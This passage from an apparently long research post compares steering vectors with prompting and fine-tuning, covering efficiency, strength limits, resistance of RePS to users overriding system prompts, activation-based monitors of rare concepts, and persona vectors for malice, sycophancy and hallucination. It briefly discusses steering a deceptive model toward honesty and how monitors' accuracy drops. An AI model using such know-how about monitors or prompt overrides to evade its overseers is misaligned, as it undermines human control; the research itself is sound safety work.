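Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. But prompting improved a lot from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and between the two versions of Gemini 1.5, while vectors improved little or not at all. If later models are also better at following instructions, prompts probably still have the advantage.

### Speed, context space and strength

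Making a vector by subtracting activations is faster and takes less compute than fine-tuning, as Turner's group had hoped. But the vectors that came closest to matching prompting and fine-tuning, ReFT-r1 and the Gemini vectors, needed training. The quickest method, the difference in means, scored less than half as high as ReFT-r1. Researchers have therefore mostly not found speed and competitive performance in the same vector.

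Steering vectors also save context space, as the group had hoped, and running a model with them takes almost no extra compute. In *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, Turner described the extra compute as zero, since adding a vector amounts to changing a bias.

In the Stanford NLP note *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, first author of *AXBENCH*, considers how much this saving matters. A model keeps keys and values in memory for every token of its context. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token instruction takes up about 2.4% of that memory, while a vector adds about 0.02%. The instruction's share shrinks as the conversation gets longer. Wu gives different figures in his text and table for the extra computation a prompt needs, but both are below 0.1% for a 400-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens. He advises researchers to begin with a prompting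 baseline and avoid vague claims that steering is efficient.

The saving is larger if the alternative is a prompt with hundreds of worked examples, as in the Gemini tests. Even then, a developer can use context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. According to the GPT-2-XL post, this takes more effort and computation than steering, but Greenblatt considered it good enough to make the saving unimportant.

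Steering strength can also be adjusted continuously, as hoped, but only within limits. When Turner's group added the " weddings" vector at layer 16 of GPT-2-XL, its effect grew steadily up to a coefficient of 3 without making unrelated sentences less likely. Above 3, the model got worse at predicting text. In Wu and colleagues' tests, raising the strength always made the model worse at answering the request, with every steering method. In the earlier layers, a strong enough vector made the concept it was meant to add less prominent. On anti-steerable inputs, raising the strength moves the behaviour in the wrong direction.

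### Reaching what prompts and training cannot

Turner had argued that a vector can still help when more fine-tuning no longer does. A comment under *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* compares such a vector to the smell of doughnuts, which makes a hungry person want them more even if they already turn towards the shop every time. The commenter wasn't sure that language models work this way. The evidence is mixed. CAA had an effect beyond that of fine-tuning for some behaviours in Llama 2, but the trained vector had no clear effect beyond that of LoRA in Gemini.

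Vectors may have a stronger advantage in suppressing a behavior. If a developer's system prompt forbids a certain date format and a user tells the model to use it anyway, a model that follows instructions well may obey the user. The same ability to follow instructions that makes prompting effective can therefore make a prompt easy to override, whereas a user who can only type has no direct way to remove a vector.

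Stanford NLP points to Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), a method for training such interventions, as evidence. In Gemma models, RePS resisted attacks that defeated prompts meant to suppress a behaviour, and it worked better than system prompts as the context grew longer. In ordinary steering towards a concept, RePS narrowed the gap with prompting but still did worse. These results give the group's hope some practical support, because steering can keep working where a prompt fails, but they don't show that a vector can produce behaviour no prompt could.

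*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that asking a deceptive model to be honest might not work, but changing its activations might force it to behave well. CAA needs hundreds of contrasting examples to find a vector, and nobody can collect that many from a model that rarely does harm. The paper proposes optimising a vector on one example instead. In Gemini, the benefit of training on one question disappeared after an update, so developers would need to check such a vector on each new model.

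These comparisons mostly don't test whether vectors can change a model's priorities or only its style. Most of the concepts in *AXBENCH* are subjects or features of the text, and TruthfulQA measures answers to questions. Hume's secret-keeping test would come closer, but the model might reveal the secret because the vector disrupts its ability to follow the original instruction.

### Monitoring and training with vectors

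The same directions compare better with other methods when used to read activations than when used to change them. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a passage, measuring the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it (guessing gives 0.5). The difference in means averaged 0.942, a linear probe 0.940, and a language model asked to rate the passages 0.929. But most of the passages were easy to tell apart, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

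A monitor usually looks for something rare, and all the methods did worse when only about 1% of the passages contained the concept. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the relevant passages and raises few false alarms. It fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.71 and 0.79 for the difference in means, and from at least 0.85 to at most 0.50 for the language model's ratings. Vectors therefore clearly outperformed prompting here, and they also need far less computation than asking a second model to read everything.

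The linear probe detected concepts well but steered poorly, as Greenblatt had suspected a classifier might. He thought the difference in means could both detect and steer. It detected concepts as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well, but still far worse than a prompt. Linear artificial tomography was much weaker at detection, scoring 0.712, but Wu and colleagues paired its examples at random, so they didn't test the method with carefully contrasting inputs.

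Activation differences can also help people find out what a model was fine-tuned to do. In a technique called the Activation Difference Lens, researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text and subtract the activations. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations makes it write text that resembles its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

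In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are used to track and shift a model's character. To compute one, the researchers instruct a model to show a trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and then to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. A developer can measure how far new activations point along this vector to see whether the trait is becoming stronger during a conversation or training run.

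The same researchers also proposed preventative steering, which supports fine-tuning by adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the training data puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* applies the idea to teaching a model new facts. A true fact that a model has never seen is hard for it to distinguish from an invented one. Training on new facts could therefore teach the model only those facts, or it could also make the model more likely to make claims in which it has low confidence. The experiments test whether this training increases hallucination and whether preventative steering can limit the increase. Instructing the model to make things up, only during training, might have a similar effect to preventative steering,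 so prompting is the natural baseline here too.
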